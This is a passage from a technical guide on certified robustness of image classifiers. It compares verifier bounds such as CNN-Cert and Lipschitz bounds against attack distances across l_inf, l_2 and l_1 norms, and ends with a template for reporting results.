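where α is the fractional part of ε1/ε∞. If the ratio is a whole number, this simplifies to √(ε1 · ε∞). The formula does not contain d. For another l_p norm with p above 1, α² becomes α^q and the square root becomes a q-th root, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The table applies the formulas to the radii that Croce and Hein chose for their experiments. The last three columns are l_2 radii.

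| Dataset | ε1 | ε∞ | Best conversion of one certificate | Both balls, any classifier | Convex hull, linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.105 | 0.316 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 2/255 | 0.036 | 0.037 | 0.125 |

The second certificate adds almost nothing in general, but it roughly triples the radius if the classifier is linear. The convex hull gives a radius at most about 3.8 times that of the two balls for 784 coordinates, and 5.3 times for 3,072.

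A ReLU network is linear only as long as no neuron switches state. Croce and Hein therefore measure the distance from the input to the nearest point where a neuron switches, and the distance to the decision boundary of the network's linear function around the input. In the convex hull formula, they replace ε1 with the smaller of these two distances in l_1, and ε∞ with the smaller in l_inf. They also train networks to have larger linear regions so that the radii are useful.

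Inserting ordinary certified radii into the convex hull formula can produce a false certificate. Suppose a two-dimensional input has certified radii ε∞ = 1 and ε1 = 1.6, and the network misclassifies only a tiny region around the perturbation (1.05, 0.6). Both certificates are true, because this perturbation has an l_inf norm of 1.05 and an l_1 norm of 1.65. The formula that holds for any classifier gives a safe l_2 radius of 1.17. The convex hull formula gives 1.37, which is false here because the misclassified perturbation has an l_2 norm of only 1.21.

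### CNN-Cert's bounds in three norms

The *CNN-Cert* results date from 2018 and no longer show what the best tools can do. They are still useful for learning to read such tables, because they list certified radii and attack distances under all three norms for many networks. The AAAI version and the appendix of the longer version, which contains the 2-layer network below, both label the three rows for each network l_inf, l_2 and l_1, in that order. The numbers fit these labels, since no l_inf distance between two images can exceed 1.

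The network has 5 filters per layer and 3,380 hidden neurons. The radii are averages over ten MNIST images with random targets. The certified share is the certified radius divided by the attack distance.

| Norm | CNN-Cert | Global Lipschitz bound | Attack distance | Certified share, CNN-Cert | Certified share, Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_inf | 0.0416 | 0.0071 | 0.1145 | 36% | 6% |
| l_2 | 0.1572 | 0.2574 | 2.6119 | 6% | 10% |
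| l_1 | 0.3266 | 0.9868 | 15.3137 | 2% | 6% |

From l_inf to l_1, CNN-Cert's certified radius grows by a factor of 8 and the attack distance by a factor of 134, so the radius falls from 36 percent of the attack distance to 2 percent.

The true distance is at most the attack distance, so the 36 percent share under l_inf means that CNN-Cert certified at least 36 percent of the true distance. The 2 percent share under l_1 is harder to interpret, because a weak attack would also make it small. But the Lipschitz bound shows that the true l_1 distance averages at least 0.9868, so CNN-Cert certified at most 0.3266/0.9868, or 33 percent, of it. If all the runs used the same images and targets, CNN-Cert was therefore looser under l_1 than under l_inf on this network, however weak the attack was. The same argument doesn't show whether it was also looser under l_2, because the upper limit there is 61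 percent, above the 36 percent for l_inf.

We would expect this pattern from a tool that encloses the inputs of hidden neurons in a box, as described earlier, but it also depends on the network. On a fully connected MNIST network with two layers and 20 neurons per layer, CNN-Cert's shares were 43, 42 and 34 percent under l_inf, l_2 and l_1. The attack distances were 0.087, 1.90 and 15.9, similar to those in the table. An exact solver found an average l_inf distance of 0.083, so CNN-Cert's share of the true distance under l_inf was 45 percent.

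On the 2-layer network, the Lipschitz bound is nearly six times smaller than CNN-Cert's radius under l_inf, but 1.6 times as large under l_2 and 3.0 times as large under l_1. This advantage disappears on the 3-layer network, where the Lipschitz bound is 0.122 under l_2 and 0.170 under l_1, compared with 0.223 and 0.506 for CNN-Cert. The Lipschitz bound multiplies one factor per layer, and by six layers it is close to zero in every norm. It takes almost no time to compute, so a tool can calculate both bounds for each image and keep the larger.

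Combining the l_inf and l_1 certificates would have given a smaller l_2 radius than certifying l_2 directly. For a single image with the average l_inf and l_1 radii from the table, Croce and Hein's formula, which holds for any classifier, would give an l_2 radius of 0.043, compared with the 0.157 that CNN-Cert certified.

### Fragile network or loose verifier

When one network has a smaller certified radius than another, comparing their attack distances gives a first indication of why. If the attack distance is also smaller by a similar factor, the first network is probably more fragile. If it is the same or larger, the verifier is probably looser on that network.

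The *CNN-Cert* results for MNIST networks with 5 filters per layer show the effect of depth:

| Layers | Certified l_inf radius | l_inf attack distance | Share, l_inf | Share, l_2 | Share, l_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0416 | 0.1145 | 36% | 6.0% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 0.0426 | 0.1163 | 37% | 8.3% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 0.0491 | 0.1488 | 33% | 5.7% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.0305 | 0.1041 | 29% | 6.8% | 2.1% |
| 6 | 0.0244 | 0.1394 | 18% | 3.4% | 1.3% |
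| 7 | 0.0267 | 0.1495 | 18% | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 8 | 0.0237 | 0.1641 | 14% | 2.9% | 1.3% |

From two layers to eight, the certified radius falls by 43 percent and the attack distance rises by 43 percent. The drop in certified radius suggests that deeper networks are less robust, but the attack results don't support that. From four layers to five, however, the certified radius falls by 38 percent and the attack distance by 30 percent, so the 5-layer network is probably more fragile than the 4-layer one. With only one trained network per depth, that difference could be due to chance variation in training.

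Width has a similar effect. These are the 8-layer MNIST networks with 5, 10 and 20 filters per layer:

| Filters | Certified l_inf | Attack l_inf | Certified l_2 | Attack l_2 | Certified l_1 | Attack l_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0237 | 0.1641 | 0.0877 | 3.00 | 0.154 | 11.7 |
| 10 | 0.0218 | 0.1566 | 0.0884 | 2.40 | 0.173 | 11.5 |
| 20 | 0.0147 | 0.1706 | 0.0494 | 2.43 | 0.091 | 10.1 |

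The bounds seem to become looser as the number of filters rises from 5 to 20. The certified l_inf radius falls by 38 percent, while the attack distance rises by 4 percent. Under l_2 and l_1, the attack distances fall by 19 and 14 percent, but the certified radii fall by 44 and 41 percent. Fast-Lin's results also suggest looser bounds, because CNN-Cert's lead over this older and generally looser method grows from 17 to 31 percent under l_inf, even though both tools verify the same network.

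Among CNN-Cert's ordinarily trained networks, wider ones generally certify smaller radii, but certified training can change the effect of width. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) measures how tight interval bounds are on CIFAR-10 networks. Wider and deeper networks have looser bounds at initialisation, but training needs less regularisation to make up for extra width than for extra depth. After certified training, the wider networks had higher certified accuracy in every setting tested.

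Many tables omit the attack distance, which makes this test impossible. In the MaxLin experiments by Xiao and colleagues, the certified l_inf radius falls from 0.0208 on a 4-layer MNIST network to 0.0167 on an 8-layer one. Without attack distances, we can't tell how much of the fall comes from the network.

The attack distance only indicates which network is more robust, since it may change differently from the true distance. Proving that one network is more robust than another requires its certified radius to exceed the other's attack distance, which occasionally happens. CNN-Cert's radii for the 2-layer fully connected network were 0.0371, 0.789 and 5.45 under l_inf, l_2 and l_1. For ResNet-2, a network with two residual blocks, attacks found adversarial examples at average distances of 0.0348, 0.289 and 4.82. The fully connected network was therefore more robust in all three norms, on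 average over the images and targets tested. Only ten images were tested, so the l_inf and l_1 results, which had narrow margins, might not hold for the whole test set.

### Pooling and batch normalisation

The *CNN-Cert* paper reports that LeNet's certified bounds are "much larger" without pooling than with it, and that a network's bounds are smaller with batch normalisation than without. It suggests that such findings give insight into how architecture affects certified robustness, and that CNN-Cert could help in the search for more robust networks. Readers can check both findings against the paper's own attack distances.

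| Norm | With pooling: certified | With pooling: attack | Without pooling: certified | Without pooling: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_inf | 0.0120 | 0.1705 | 0.0273 | 0.1240 |
| l_2 | 0.0654 | 5.13 | 0.2051 | 3.78 |
| l_1 | 0.179 | 21.6 | 0.666 | 22.2 |

The certified radius is 2.3 to 3.7 times as large without pooling as with it. But under l_inf and l_2, attacks needed larger input changes to fool the network with pooling than the one without, and under l_1 they needed changes of about the same size. The attacks therefore give no evidence that pooling makes the network fragile, and the most likely explanation for its smaller certified radius is that CNN-Cert's bounds for max-pooling are loose.

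The MaxLin experiments provide stronger evidence because they apply better pooling bounds to what appears to be the same LeNet. The CNN-Cert radii they report are almost identical to the original ones. MaxLin raised the l_inf radius from 0.0120 to 0.0209, the l_2 radius from 0.065 to 0.118 and the l_1 radius from 0.179 to 0.323. These increases close 58, 37 and 30 percent of the gap to the version without pooling, respectively, without changing the weights. At least that much of the gap therefore came from the verifier, and a tighter one might close more.

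For batch normalisation, the *CNN-Cert* paper has a 4-layer network with 5 filters per layer in two versions:

| Norm | Plain: certified | Plain: attack | Batch normalisation: certified | Batch normalisation: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_inf | 0.0492 | 0.1488 | 0.0105 | 0.0785 |
| l_2 | 0.179 | 3.14 | 0.033 | 0.87 |
| l_1 | 0.336 | 14.5 | 0.060 | 6.1 |

With batch normalisation, the attack distances also fall, by 47, 72 and 58 percent, so the network is probably more fragile. This isn't proven, because the attack distances with batch normalisation are still larger than the certified radii without it. The certified radii fall further, by about 80 percent in every norm, and the certified share drops from 33 to 13 percent under l_inf, which suggests that the verifier is also looser.

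The global Lipschitz bound gives an l_2 radius of 0.302 for the network with batch normalisation, which is nine times CNN-Cert's radius and larger than any certified l_2 radius for the plain network. If that figure is right, it reverses the ranking of the two networks by best certified l_2 radius. But it is suspiciously large, because the same bound gives only 0.049 for the plain network, which is much harder to attack. A program that omitted batch normalisation's scaling factors would produce this kind of error, so the bound should be recomputed before anyone relies on it.

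### How the attack changes the certified share

Different attacks can give the same verifier quite different certified shares. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image. For each image, they recorded the smallest adversarial distance any attack found, then scored each attack by how close it came to these distances.

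For one network, the score can be written in terms of average distances. Let m be an attack's average distance over the correctly classified images, m* the average of the best known distances, and E the radius at which every image has a known adversarial example. Distances above E count as E. The score is

(E − m)/(E − m*)

An attack that matches the best known distance on every image scores 100 percent. Suppose E is 10, m* is 4 and a verifier certifies an average radius of 2. The certified share is then 50 percent when measured against the best known distances. An attack that scores 70 percent has an average distance of 5.8, and measuring against that distance instead would lower the certified share to 34 percent.

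The scores below are averages over five CIFAR-10 networks. The *CNN-Cert* experiments use the EAD attack for l_1 and the CW attack for the other norms. Foolbox and ART are software libraries.

| Norm | Best single attack | Score | Attack of the type CNN-Cert used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_inf | APGD_t | 97.6% | CW, in ART and AdvLib | 62.5% |
| l_1 | PDPGD | 93.2% | EAD, in Foolbox | 70% |
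| l_1 | PDPGD | 93.2% | EAD, in ART | 53.3% |

These scores suggest that the attack distances in *CNN-Cert* were larger than necessary, which made its certified shares too small. The scores do not transfer directly, because *CNN-Cert* used MNIST networks, targeted attacks and its own settings.

The library used to run an attack matters as much as the choice of attack. Under l_1, APGD scored about 91 percent in its original implementation and 26 percent in ART. ART restarted the attack five times by default, which used up the budget before the attack could try smaller distances. On ImageNet networks, the original implementation scored 36 percent under l_2 and 39 percent under l_inf, while the AdvLib version, which used a different loss function, scored 96 and 97 percent.

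No single attack scored 100 percent in any norm, so it is sensible to run several and keep the smallest distance for each image. Measuring every adversarial example in all three norms takes almost no extra compute and would have exposed the weak l_2 attack on LeNet. The results should list the attacks, their library versions and their budgets, because a later study with better attacks will get larger certified shares from the same certificates.

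### Which comparisons are legitimate

The safest comparison is still the ratio of two tools' certified radii on the same network and images, under one norm. These ratios have no units, so they can stand side by side for different norms. The *CNN-Cert* appendix compares CNN-Cert with CROWN on 8-layer MNIST networks that differ in their activation. The table gives CNN-Cert's lead in average certified radius:

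| Activation | l_inf | l_2 | l_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sigmoid | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Arctan | 62% | 86% | 111% |
| Tanh | 146% | 242% | 260% |

The two tools use the same enclosing lines for ReLU and certify the same radii. For tanh, CNN-Cert's lines are more accurate, so it certifies much larger radii, by a margin that depends on the norm. A claim such as "CNN-Cert certifies radii up to 260 percent larger" is therefore true only for one activation under one norm.

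The certified share can be compared across norms and networks, but only cautiously. A difference of a few percentage points may come from the attack, which can be stronger in one norm or on one network than another. A fall from 36 to 2 percent is harder to attribute to the attack. The shares also seem fairly stable across samples of images. On the plain 4-layer MNIST network, CNN-Cert's l_inf share was 33 percent with both 10 and 100 images.

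Averaging certified radii over norms is not a valid way to compare verifiers, because l_1 radii are usually much larger and dominate the result. On the 2-layer network, CNN-Cert's three radii average 0.175 and those of the Lipschitz bound average 0.417. The Lipschitz bound therefore appears more than twice as good, although CNN-Cert's l_inf radius is nearly six times as large. Averaging the ratios isn't much better. The geometric mean of the Lipschitz bound's three ratios to CNN-Cert is 0.95, which suggests a near tie even though the Lipschitz bound is much worse under l_inf and clearly better under l_2 and l_1.

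For a single figure that covers several norms, the combined score of Jiang and colleagues is a better choice. Croce and Hein report its complement, the share of images for which at least one ball remains uncertified. They set a lower limit beside it, the share for which an attack succeeds in at least one ball. For their MNIST radii of 0.1, 0.3 and 1 under l_inf, l_2 and l_1, two of the networks gave these results on 1,000 test images:

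| Training | Broken by an attack | Not certified in all three balls |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, l_inf only | 4.7% | 100% |
| Croce and Hein's method for all norms | 12.4% | 20.8% |

The first network looks more robust if we compare only the attack results, but the second does if we compare only the certificates. The second network's true error lies between 12.4 and 20.8 percent, while the first's could be anywhere from 4.7 to 100 percent, so these results do not show which is more robust. On CIFAR-10, the bounds for Croce and Hein's network were 63.8 and 64.6 percent, so its error at the chosen radii is known to within 0.8 percentage points.

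### A reporting table

The table below covers one tool on one network, with a column for each norm. The report should list the network file, its training method, its accuracy on unchanged images, the tool's version and settings, and the machine used above the table. Some cells contain CNN-Cert's results for the 2-layer MNIST network as an example, and the empty cells mark what a new comparison should add.

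| Entry | l_inf | l_2 | l_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of images; targeted or untargeted | 10; random target | 10; random target | 10; random target |
| Search tolerance and time limit | | | |
| Mean certified radius | 0.0416 | 0.1572 | 0.3266 |
| Median certified radius | | | |
| Images whose radius came from another norm's certificate | | | |
| Attacks, with versions and budgets | CW | CW | EAD |
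| Mean attack distance | 0.1145 | 2.6119 | 15.3137 |
| Certified share | 36% | 6% | 2% |
| Mean exact distance, if a complete tool can find it | | | |
| Radius relative to a baseline tool | 1.15 × Fast-Lin | 1.14 × Fast-Lin | 1.13 × Fast-Lin |
| 95 percent interval for that ratio, from paired images | | | |
| Verified accuracy at each tested radius | | | |
| Seconds per certified radius | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
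| Time-outs, memory failures and unsupported cases | | | |
| Certificates checked by attack, and number refuted | | | |
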